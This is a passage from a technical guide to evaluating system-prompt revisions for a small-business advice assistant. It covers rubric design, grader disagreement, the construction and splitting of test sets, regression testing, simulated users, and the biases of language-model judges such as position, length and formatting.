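Experts often disagree even when they apply written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 34 criteria that HealthBench shares across conversations. The physicians split on 22.5% of the items, where an item is one criterion applied to one reply. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people answering "met" at random at that rate would split on about 35% of items. The physicians therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, but by less than the 22.5% figure alone suggests.

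Few of the splits came from some physicians being more lenient or strict than others. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the choice of criterion 15.8%, while the remaining 82% depended on the particular item or on chance. The clearest practical lesson is to supply missing information. Physicians split on 28.0% of items when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty and 13.4% when the conversation was clear but the medical question itself was uncertain. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so adding it would leave most disputes in place, but it is easy to do. If graders disagree about the baker because they don't know what rent she would pay, the developers can put the rent in her message.

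Rewording the rubric may help less than expected. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the clauses on which five model judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with human experts did not increase. On two other sets, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. A clearer criterion can lead everyone to apply the same wrong standard, so someone who knows what the team meant has to read the new wording.

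### Standards change as people read

The advice to write criteria before seeing version B's replies is hard to follow because people often discover what they want only by reading replies. Shankar and colleagues (2024) called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known people and things from tweets. Two participants first required everything it picked out to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs, both wanted to require this of only most items. Another saw the model turn the hashtag #Nike into "Nike" and realised they had never decided whether to allow that. Participants also added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output.

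A study of nine people working for up to 40 minutes each can't show how common drift is or whether it eventually stops. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would end it, because the participants were adapting their standards to what the model produced. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes among domain experts and lay users, and raises the question of whether people were refining their standards or just reacting to the outputs they saw. The distinction matters a great deal when comparing two prompts. A team improves its rubric if it learns from version B's replies that a good answer may begin with a question, but it has only got used to version B if it decides a little sarcasm is refreshing after reading forty sarcastic replies.

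The developers can make most of their changes to the rubric early, by grading a few dozen of version A's replies and revising the rubric until it stops changing much. They then freeze it as rubric 1 and use it to grade the replies from both prompts. If version B's replies reveal a real gap in the rubric, the developers write rubric 2 and regrade the replies from both prompts, with the labels hidden and the order shuffled again.

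Suppose that under version 1 of the rubric, 20 of A's 50 replies and 40 of B's name the flaw. The developers then decide that asking the baker for her February sales should count too. Under version 2, A has 27 successes and B has 42, so B's lead shrinks from 20 to 15. If they had regraded only B, its lead would have grown to 22. (These counts are invented.)

Regrading takes little work if the team has kept every reply. The team should store each verdict with its rubric version number, and keep a short log of what changed in the rubric, why, and which reply prompted the change. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* suggests repairing an existing criterion before adding a new one, and merging criteria only when they are true duplicates. The team should never compare scores from different rubric versions, and should use a frozen rubric for the final comparison on the 200 held-out cases. It can also use stored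 results to answer later questions. For example, *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) identified 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health, so any laboratory that has kept its results for each conversation can now calculate a mental health score without grading anything again.

### When the graders are both right

Some disagreements are mistakes, as when a grader overlooks a sentence or judges the same reply differently later in the day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same borderline biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. The bakery team can measure this inconsistency by giving graders some replies a second time without telling them.

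Other disagreements remain after a careful second reading. One grader thinks an adult who wants to take the risk of opening a second shop should hear about the risk once and then get the help she asked for. Another thinks the assistant should keep returning to the risk because she may lose her house. Both understand the plan and the reply. To identify these disputes, the team can have the graders exchange reasons. If they disagreed because one of them missed a fact, that grader will usually change the verdict. If both keep their verdicts, they probably want different things from the assistant.

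Calculating the result separately for each grader is more informative than averaging their grades, which would produce a number that represents neither view. If version B wins under both graders, the team can release it without settling the argument. If B wins under only one, whoever is responsible for the product has to choose between the two views, and should write the choice into the behavioural specification so that the next grader doesn't have to guess.

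### When the specification has no answer

Sometimes graders disagree because the specification contradicts itself or doesn't cover the case. Suppose a user writes, "I signed the lease yesterday. Just write the announcement." Under the new line, the model should start with the flaw, but the user asked only for the announcement. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that when principles conflict or are incomplete, the people who rank outputs have a good deal of discretion. In practice, whoever grades this case decides how the product should behave.

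In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such gaps by using models to write more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one request, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%. Twelve models answered the requests, and their replies differed substantially on more than 70,000 of them.

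The researchers then had three model judges check replies from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. The judges found a problem with all five replies in 9.7% of the cases where the models disagreed most, and in 0.7% of the cases where the models disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues argue that when very different replies all fail, the specification itself is probably at fault. They also read examples and found principles that contradicted each other, though models from one company could share a weakness too. The judges all had the full text of the Spec but agreed in only about 70% of their pairwise comparisons, and they often disagreed because they interpreted its wording differently. The bakery team can copy the method with little effort by running each test case several times, picking out the cases where the replies differ most, and checking whether anything in its specification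 determines which reply is better.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that models met 41.1% of unstated requirements by default, but that prompts which left requirements out were twice as likely to get worse when the model or the prompt changed. This could easily happen to the bakery assistant. Version A's prompt didn't mention civility because the model was already civil, and the new line disrupted that civility. The paper also reports that stating every requirement did not consistently help, because models have a limited ability to follow many instructions and the instructions can conflict. This limits a rubric less, since a grader can check its criteria one at a time. The developers can therefore test for civility in every case, and add a line about it to the prompt only if the replies show that the model needs one.

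## Building the test cases and the regression suite

A rubric can grade only the replies that the test cases produce. If no case contains a sound plan that looks risky, version B can needlessly alarm florists who have such plans and still get a perfect score. The developers therefore have to decide which messages to test and in what proportions.

### Where cases come from

Once an assistant has users, its logs contain spelling mistakes, missing context and odd subjects that nobody on the team would have invented. But most of the messages are routine. If one real request in ten involves a flawed plan, as in the earlier invented example, the developers would have to read about 1,500 requests to find 150. Logs also underrepresent people who gave up. An owner who got one breezy answer about a lease may never have asked about leases again. The messages may also contain names and bank details,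 which the team must replace without changing the figures that make the plan flawed.

Complaints help teams find failures much faster, but they overrepresent missed warnings, as the earlier comparison of complaint counts showed. Anthropic suggests turning bug reports and support requests into test cases, starting with the failures that affect users most. Descript, which makes video-editing software, built its tests from real users' projects and can replay them within six hours of a model change. According to Anthropic's *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (2026), signs of user dissatisfaction now drive that process.

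Experts can write questions about dangers that rarely appear in the logs, such as a personal guarantee hidden in a lease. But an accountant tends to write a tidy message with all the relevant figures, which makes the flaw easier to spot. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, warn that a set made entirely of polished expert questions will miss important failures. They start with real questions, barely edited, add expert ones for situations that users seldom raise, and fill the remaining gaps with model-generated ones.

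Generated test cases cost almost nothing, but they can misrepresent what real users ask. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared 1,851 generated questions for a university chatbot with 322 from a student survey. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' averaged 6.8, and one student wrote just "Timetable?". For 49% of the students' questions, no single page in the chatbot's documents contained the answer, whereas every generated question could be answered from one page.

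The difference would have led the developers to choose the wrong search method. On the generated questions, the slowest of three methods put the right page among its top five results 90% of the time, compared with 82% for the fastest. On the students' questions, both did so 53% of the time, but the slowest took eight times as long. People may write more tersely in a survey than when they need an answer, but *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) also found generated questions more specific and technical than human ones on three of its four datasets.

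The bakery team is safer asking a model to vary a real message than to invent one. From the caterer's message, the model can produce a misspelled version, one about a food truck, and one in which she already has 14 signed bookings.

### Filling in the 300 cases

The developers begin with a list of situations, so that the set doesn't just reflect whichever messages they found first. The list covers six kinds of flaw: sales figures from too short a period, no customers yet, debts due before the income arrives, dependence on one customer, a missing licence, and prices below cost. They collect 25 cases of each. Within each kind, they vary how openly the user reveals the flaw and what she asks for, since a request for a party checklist calls for a different reply from a request for an opinion.

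Half of the 90 sound plans, like the florist's, look risky at first. These cases show whether the new line makes the assistant warn people needlessly. Anthropic's tests of web search likewise include questions that need a search (the weather) and questions that don't (who founded Apple). Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests.

Matched pairs are especially useful. If version B warns both the caterer with no other bookings and the caterer with 14, it is probably reacting to the van loan rather than the missing bookings. In a third of the 60 unrelated requests, the user mentions a harmless plan in passing, because a stray warning seems most likely in those cases.

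The finished set has this (invented) composition:

| Situation | Usage logs | Complaints | Accountants | Model-generated variants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed plan | 60 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 150 |
| Sound plan | 40 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 90 |
| Unrelated request | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 60 |
| **Total** | **150** | **30** | **50** | **70** | **300** |

To find 60 flawed plans in the logs, the developers read about 600 requests, which also contain more than enough examples for the rest of that column. If they pick the 600 at random, they can estimate how common each situation is in real use. They will need those estimates later because the test set deliberately contains a higher share of flawed plans than real use does.

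They store each case with its source, its situation, notes on any flaw, and one reply that an accountant considers good. Anthropic recommends including such a reply to show that the task is solvable and that the graders work. A very different reply may be just as good, so the stored reply isn't an answer key. But if it fails the rubric, somebody needs to fix the case or the rubric before blaming the assistant.

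### Splitting the set

The developers should split the test cases by family, so that a message and its variants all go into the same set. If the caterer's message goes into the development set and its misspelled copy into the held-out set, the developers will reword the prompt until it handles the original, and the copy will then pass too, even if the prompt works no better for new users.

A family contains an original message, all its variants, and any other messages from the same customer. The team gives every case a family number, searches the texts for unrecorded near-copies, and shuffles the families. It then assigns families to the development set until that set has 50 flawed plans, 30 sound ones and 20 unrelated requests, which leaves 100, 60 and 40 for the held-out set. The team may need to swap a few families at the end to reach these counts, because a matched pair puts a flawed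 plan and a sound one in the same family.

The baker, caterer and florist families should go straight into the development set without being shuffled, because the developers have already read their messages. So should any other complaints that influenced the new line in the prompt. Somebody who isn't editing the prompt should keep the held-out cases.

### When 20 to 50 cases are too few

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 real failures. A set that size is much worse at revealing side effects than at revealing a large improvement in the behaviour that prompted the edit. For example, a set of 30 cases in the bakery team's proportions would have nine sound plans. If version B cut the success rate on sound plans from 90% to 70%, the expected number of good replies would fall from about eight to about six, which could easily happen by chance. With 90 sound plans, it would fall from 81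 to 63, which would be much less likely to happen by chance.

Rare situations are also likely to be missing. A situation that makes up 2% of requests has a 55% chance of not appearing among 30 randomly chosen cases. The right number of cases depends on a sample-size calculation, but a team should certainly use more than 50 before claiming that an edit has done no harm elsewhere.

### Measuring progress and catching regressions

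Version A names the flaw in only 40% of flawed plans, so those cases leave plenty of room to measure improvement. A regression suite is meant to catch decline, so it tests things the assistant already does well, and almost every case should pass every time.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends building the suite from core tasks and past failures, and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompt or the underlying documents change. Testers then look for broken constraints, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, and ignore harmless changes in wording. They have to run the whole suite even if an edit seems narrow. For prompts built from modules, *Instruction Bleed* (2026) requires developers to retest all the other modules after adding one.

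The bakery team starts its suite with 40 development cases, all sound plans or unrelated requests that version A answered well in at least 19 of 20 trials. It takes none from the held-out set, because developers rerun a regression suite at every edit and read the failures, and they would soon have seen the held-out cases.

A suite will produce failures even when nobody has changed anything. If each of the 40 cases passes 98% of the time, the chance that all of them pass in one run is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, so most runs will contain at least one failure. Grading adds more noise. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which models build web applications and then modify them, 5.2% of tests that an application had passed no longer passed on a later rerun. Some applications had broken, but in other cases the model judge had probably just given a different verdict.

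*From Prompting to Engineering* (2026) treats how to define a regression in such variable systems as an open problem. The bakery team can use a simple rule: when a case fails, run it ten more times with each version, and count a regression if B fails at least three times and A fails fewer than three. A case that still passes 98% of the time would fail three or more of ten runs less than 0.1% of the time, while one that has dropped to 60% would do so 83% of the time. Because the second case would still pass a single initial run 60% of the time, it is worth running every case several times from the start.

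A case moves from the progress tests to the regression suite once the assistant handles it reliably. Anthropic calls this graduating. Three passes in a row are not enough, as the earlier table of clean runs shows, but the team can apply the same standard as before, 19 passes in 20 trials. If version B meets that standard on the baker's message and the team releases B, the baker's case joins the suite so that the team will notice if a later edit makes the assistant cheerful again.

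As cases move into the regression suite, the team needs harder ones to measure progress. Qodo, a company that makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests did not show the model's gains on longer tasks.

A regression case that has passed for a year is still useful, though the team might run it weekly instead of at every edit. The team should retire a case when the product no longer offers the service, the specification has changed, a tax threshold in the message is out of date, or another case tests the same thing. Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep 65% of their test set unchanged between rounds, so that scores remain comparable, and refresh the rest. They also lock the core set before each run and don't change it in response to the results. Otherwise it would be easy to find a reason to retire the cases that the new version fails.

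### Checks without a reference answer

Graders can detect many faults from the user's message and the reply alone. A reminder about an unpaid invoice must include the amount and due date the user supplied. Every sales figure in a reply to the baker must come from her message or follow from it by arithmetic. A program can check the reminder, but checking the sales figures may require a person or a model judge.

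Other checks forbid certain content. For example, no reply may tell an owner to stop paying payroll taxes, and no reply about an invoice may warn her about her business in general. Searching for forbidden words works badly, because a search for "payroll taxes" would also flag advice to pay them on time. Writing down the forbidden claim and having a grader look for it works better. An empty reply would pass these checks, so each case also needs something that the reply must contain.

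Developers can also compare replies to related messages, a method called metamorphic testing. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) explains that the tester changes the input in a controlled way and specifies whether the output should stay the same or change predictably. If the developer rewords the baker's message without changing the facts, the assistant should still name the flaw. If the developer adds eleven months of strong sales to the message, the warning about December should disappear. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) automated this kind of test in *LLMORPH* and applied 36 such relations between inputs and outputs to three models.

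The method produces many false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) attributes 24% of the false alarms on one task to questions with more than one valid answer. For instance, a model asked how Charles II was related to Charles I could correctly answer "son" one time and "successor" the next. The bakery team should therefore check whether both replies name the flaw and ignore differences in wording.

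Chance also causes false alarms. If the assistant names the flaw in 80% of its replies to either wording, one reply to each wording will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The team therefore needs several trials of each wording before it blames the wording for a difference. Replies can also be consistent but bad, as when an assistant congratulates everybody. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) therefore includes a sample for human calibration in its minimum test suite, along with a fixed set of cases, records of prompt and model versions, and automated checks.

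### Growing the tests along with the prompt

Few teams work this methodically. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners who build products on language models and found that their test sets were often just lists of examples in a shared document. One team had three developers try roughly 100 queries over an hour or two and locked in the system prompt when the results looked good. Another practitioner said human review was practical only about once a month.

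Lee and Kahng built a tool that combines building test cases with regression testing. It generates inputs that the current prompt may handle badly. When the user marks an output as wrong and explains why, the tool generates similar inputs to show whether the explanation holds beyond the first example. It then suggests a prompt revision and reruns every case collected so far.

Sixteen people, recruited through university mailing lists, used this tool and a simpler one without the generated cases and suggestions. They had up to ten minutes with each to write a prompt for moderating comments, on a campus forum in one task and a restaurant review site in the other. Afterwards they labelled 20 real comments as acceptable or problematic. Lee and Kahng measured how well the model's decisions matched these labels using the F1 score, which is 1 when the model flags exactly the comments the participant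 labelled problematic and falls when it misses some or flags others.

| Average per participant | Full tool | Simpler tool |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Cases in the test set | 14.19 | 7.94 |
| Words in the final prompt | 111 | 81 |
| Decisions changed from the starting prompt, out of 20 | 4.25 | 3.25 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in changed decisions was not. All 16 participants changed at least one decision with the full tool, while four changed none with the simpler one. With so few participants, it is unclear whether the full tool led to more changes. The number of changed decisions matters less than the F1 score, because a prompt can change many decisions for the worse.

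The F1 result is encouraging, though each score rests on only 20 comments, few of them clear violations. Participants also labelled the comments after using the tool, which may have helped them decide what they wanted, a useful effect but a different one from improving the prompt. And because the full tool added several features at once, we can't tell from the study how much the growing test set contributed. In a separate simulation with fixed moderation rules, one round of revision raised accuracy from 40% to 50% with the explanations and similar cases, but only to 43% without them.

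Moderation decisions are also easier to mark as right or wrong than advice to a baker. Participants complained that the generated examples resembled one another, and one wanted to hide cases whose results never changed. This method suits the bakery team's development set, but cases based on a prompt's known failures cannot replace the held-out set. Lee and Kahng used separate comments for their own measurement.

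### Simulated users

Each case so far is a single message. In a longer conversation, the baker's second message depends on the reply she got, so the developers can't just replay an old conversation. If version B asks for her February sales, her logged reply, "Thanks! How many balloons?", no longer makes sense. The developers can cut a logged conversation before one of the assistant's turns and grade only the next reply, which preserves the user's real words but tests a single turn. To test a whole conversation without people, they need a language model to play the baker.

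The best evidence for this approach comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which collected 909 conversations in which people talked to nine models about mathematics problems and writing tasks. It compared people's ratings of the assistants with ratings from simulated conversations. The correlation was 0.77 for mathematics and 0.70 for writing when the simulator had a profile of a real user's habits and knowledge, and 0.61 and 0.55 when it had no profile. The simulations cost less than 3% as much as the human study.

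Those correlations describe averages over groups of conversations, and the nine assistants included both strong and weak models. Versions A and B run on the same model and differ by one line, so telling them apart is probably harder.

Later studies found that simulated users are too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same assistant. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and it almost never wrote a short one.

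*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 16 subject areas, including finance. Simulated users revealed more about themselves and praised the assistant more. A simulated baker may therefore volunteer the February figures that a good assistant would have to ask a real baker for.

The choice of simulator also affects the score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model that played the customer, and the assistant's success rate ranged from 67% to 76%. They also compared simulations with real users at each level of difficulty. The average gap was 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a simulated test may be least reliable for the users the assistant already serves worse.

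These errors seem unlikely to affect both prompts equally and cancel out when testing the line about serious flaws, because its main risk is that users resent the warning. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 real sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service. Given the same conversation so far, customers who eventually didn't buy showed resistance in 25.1% of their messages, but their simulated counterparts did so in only 13.5%. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest barely reduced the difference between its errors on buyers and on non-buyers. A simulated baker would probably welcome version B's candour, even though a real one might leave the conversation.

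Better instructions may not solve this. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's prompt to correct the faults they had found, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. Training a simulator on real messages has had mixed results. Liu and colleagues found that UserLM, a model trained that way, came closest to real users of the simulators they compared, but Zhou and colleagues found that it scored below most general-purpose models. The results may differ partly because Liu and colleagues took some of their conversations from the collection used to train UserLM.

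Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold. The bakery team could run all its longer conversations with two simulators and repeat about 30 of them with people. Some of those 30 should involve real owners who are already attached to a plan, because paid volunteers pretending to own a bakery have no money at stake.

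## Using a language model as the judge, and its biases

The developers have 200 held-out cases and a rubric with five criteria for flawed plans and three for everything else. If they run each case five times with each version, they need 8,000 judgments. A person making one a minute would need about 133 hours. Soumik (2026) found in *Judging the Judges* that a comparison by a model judge cost between 0.1 and 1.5 cents, so 8,000 judgments would cost between $8 and $120.

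A tired person's mistakes are scattered and partly average out, but a model judge's bias towards long replies does not, because it is present in all 8,000 judgments.

### A judge call, step by step

A script assembles the judge's prompt from the user's message, the case notes, the reply and a criterion. For the baker's case, the instruction might be:

> Decide whether the reply meets this criterion: "The reply names the serious flaw listed in the case notes." Copy out the sentence that meets it, or write "none". Explain your decision in one sentence. Then write "met", "not met" or "cannot tell" in the verdict field.

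The judge grades one criterion per call, because GPT-4o graded much less reliably in Huynh and colleagues' study when it answered all the questions at once.

The verdict comes last so that the judge can base it on the explanation. When Soumik required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people rose from 58% to 65%. Four other judges gained two points or less. The copied sentence is also useful because a program can check that it occurs in the reply.

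The script then extracts the verdict, usually from a named field. The judge prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) instead asks for a letter in square brackets, which a program can find just as easily. Some outputs contain no readable verdict. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95.5% of the outputs from four small judges were readable. The script should repeat a failed call, and if the call keeps failing it should record a blank, since "not met" would be a made-up result. The team should also count the blanks for each version, because the missing verdicts could distort the comparison if version B's replies produce more of them.

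### Grading one reply or choosing between two

The call above is single-output grading. In pairwise grading, the judge sees the baker's message with a reply from each version, and either picks the better reply or declares a tie. This can reveal differences that a rubric misses, for example when both replies meet every criterion but one is plainly kinder. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), pairwise verdicts match human verdicts more closely, but superficial traits such as length and tone also influence them more.

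In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave replies superficial features that judges favour. This flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores. The gap is probably because a judge comparing two replies has to find a difference between them, and when their substance is similar, the only differences left are superficial.

A pairwise win may also be very weak evidence that one reply is better. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored pairs of replies on a 10-point scale, and the average gaps were 0.19 and 0.36 points. Neither model scored one set of replies significantly higher than the other. When asked to choose, the same models still picked winners, but on many questions the winner changed when they judged the pair again.

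Single-output grading suits the line about serious flaws because the criteria have yes/no answers, the team can reuse the grades when it writes version C, and the grades show when both replies are bad. A pairwise win for B might only mean that its advice was less bad than A's. Pairwise grading would suit a later revision that only adjusts the assistant's tone, when nearly every reply from both versions meets the rubric.

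### Order of presentation

The 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chat assistants, described three biases in model judges, according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). The judges favoured replies based on their position and length, and they favoured replies they had written themselves. Later researchers have measured all three biases again and found others.

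The order of the replies can affect the judge's verdict because that order is part of the prompt. Awuni and colleagues had models from four open families judge pairs of replies in both orders, making 9,312 judgments. Reversing the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% when the judge was Gemma 2.

Random variation between calls can't produce rates that high. Suppose a judge picks one particular reply with probability p in each call, whatever the order. The two calls will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. If the judge instead ignores the content and picks whichever reply comes first with probability q, the calls will disagree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma's 78.8% corresponds to a q of about 0.88.

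Soumik found almost no position bias in five mostly stronger models. But the test used pairs of identical replies, which a judge can easily call a tie. Order may matter more when the replies differ slightly.

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders, keep the verdict if it is the same both times, and record a tie if it isn't. Soumik tried this on ordinary questions from MT-Bench and on pairs from LLMBar, in which one reply is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. The table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the human label.

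| Judge | Ordinary pairs, one order | Ordinary pairs, both orders | Clear-cut pairs, one order | Clear-cut pairs, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

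Swapping the order helped a little on ordinary pairs but hurt on clear-cut ones, because when the judge was right in one order and wrong in the other, the result was a tie, which counted as an error. When a team compares two prompts, such ties pull the result towards "no difference", so swapping helps prevent a false winner but hides some real improvements.

A better judge prompt reduces the number of ties. With swapping alone, Claude Sonnet 4 judged 32.8% of the ordinary pairs to be ties. Adding instructions to give rubric scores and reason step by step lowered ties to 12.5% and raised agreement with people to 69.5%.

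### Length and polish

Long replies are often more thorough, so length is a reasonable clue to quality unless the extra words add no content. Training may strengthen a judge's preference for longer replies. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* notes that reward models, which score replies during a language model's training, also favour longer ones.

Soumik tested this with pairs of replies. In some, another model had expanded one reply to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. In others, the two replies had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text and lists. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer or formatted reply, minus the share in which it preferred the other one, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

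| Judge | Longer reply | Formatted reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Some people like headings, so part of the effect in the last column could reflect a real advantage. But two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose the formatted reply only 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two people are too few to establish the size of the gap. These judges are also well behind current models, so a team should measure its own judge before assuming it has a bias in either direction.

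Formatting is the easiest of these problems to fix, because a script can strip the markdown from both replies before the judge sees them. Having the judge reason before its verdict also helped, reducing Claude Sonnet 4's formatting score from 0.68 to 0.49. No strategy Soumik tried reduced length bias in every judge.

A confident tone is harder to remove. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a preference for authoritative, fluent writing regardless of correctness, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* notes that judges reward confidence even when the content is wrong. Soumik's figures cover only formatting, so they may not show how strongly tone affects judges. The bakery team can best protect against this bias by asking the judge about facts. Tone is less likely to affect the answer to "Does the reply point out that the sales figures cover only December?" than the answer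 to "Is the reply candid?"

### Preference for the judge's own family

A judge's bias toward its own model's replies is easy to measure wrongly. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen judge supported Qwen's replies 16 points more than other models' replies, while the Yi judge showed no such gap. But Qwen wrote the strongest replies and Yi the weakest, so the Qwen judge's preference partly reflected a real difference in quality.

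The researchers therefore held the replies fixed and changed the judge. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's replies 7.6 points more support than the other three judges did. The gap was also 7.6 points for Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. The judges may favour text that is predictable to them, since they assigned about twice the probability, on average, to each fragment of a same-family reply. Adding predictability to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove predictability caused the effect.

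Most of this bias should cancel when only the prompt changes, because the same model writes the replies under both versions. Some may remain, because the new line pushes the assistant away from its usual cheerful manner, and a judge from the same family might find version A's replies more familiar and favour them slightly. Using a judge from another family avoids that risk, and is much more important if the team changes the model and the prompt together.

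Some teams average the verdicts of several judges from different families, but the results depend on which judges they choose. In Awuni and colleagues' data, 18.5% of the outcomes differed between a balanced panel and a panel with one judge from the same family as a candidate. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that averaging cannot remove an error that all the judges share. For example, a panel of Llama and the two Gemini models would still favour long replies.

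### Leniency

While training QUEST, their family of research agents, Xie and colleagues found that their judge was too lenient. They first had it mark each report on its own, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion. About half of the reports scored close to 1, so the scores hardly separated good reports from poor ones. They suspect the judge gave high scores because it had nothing to compare each report with.

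They then had the judge declare a win, tie or loss against a reference report by a stronger model. It declared a loss almost every time, so the scores fell close to 0. They solved this by showing the judge both reports, having it score each from 0 to 10 on every criterion, and dividing the candidate's total by the sum of the two totals. A candidate with 6 points against a reference with 8 would get 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43.

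Leniency also shrinks the differences between versions. Suppose a judge passes every good reply and half of the bad ones. If version A really succeeds on 40% of flawed plans and version B on 80%, the judge will report 70% and 90%, and B's lead will fall from 40 points to 20. (These figures are invented.)

The bakery team can give the judge the accountant's stored reply as a reference, but should tell it that the reply isn't an answer key. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* warns that judges that rely only on a reference give low scores to correct answers that the reference omits. A reference can also make a lenient judge strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge that had the official answers to legal questions wrongly failed 10.8% of the replies and wrongly passed only 0.9%. It tended to fail correct answers that gave little detail.

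Xie and colleagues also checked whether the choice of judge mattered once there was a reference. Two judges each ranked the same three replies on 45 tasks. The mean Kendall's tau between their rankings was 0.674, where 1 means the rankings are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The rankings were identical on 28 tasks, differed by one swapped pair on 12, and by two swapped pairs on 5. The judges therefore agreed on the order of 113 of the 135 pairs, or 84%. They disagreed mostly about replies with close scores, which two versions of one prompt will often produce.

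### Inconsistency on repetition

Like any language model, a judge samples its words at random, so its verdict on a borderline reply can change from one run to the next. Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict makes the result more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. With five independent runs, the majority will be right 94% of the time if the judge is right 80% of the time on a given reply, but only 32% of the time if the judge is right 40% of the time.

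In *AEGIX PULSE*, a study of software that writes social media posts, Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026) took most of the usual precautions. They hid which set-up had produced each post, shuffled the order and ran the judge three times per post. The judge was fairly consistent, but human reviewers did not consistently find the same effects. The reviewers also agreed poorly with one another, so we can't tell from the study whether the judge was wrong. The results do show that a stable score isn't enough to establish an improvement.

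### Why revisions are a hard case

Developers might hope that a judge's biases affect both versions equally and cancel out. To see when they do, write the judge's score as the quality of the reply plus a bonus for length:

score = quality + c × length

The difference between the versions' average scores is then

score(B) − score(A) = [quality(B) − quality(A)] + c × [length(B) − length(A)]

If both versions produce equally long replies, the last term is zero and the bias cancels, however large c is, but the bias remains if the edit changes the length. The same applies to tone and formatting. Prompt edits tend to change length, tone and formatting, and the line about serious flaws is meant to change the tone.

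Suppose the developers add "Give fuller answers" to version A, and the result, version B, gives longer replies but no better advice. A judge with a length score of +0.40 might prefer B's reply in 60 of 100 cases and A's in 20, with 20 ties (these counts are invented). B would appear to win by three to one. Swapping the order of the replies doesn't help, because B's is longer in either position. Running more cases only makes the developers more confident in a difference that comes from the judge. A judge with a score of −0.12 might prefer B in 34 cases and A in 46, so the choice of judge would decide the winner.

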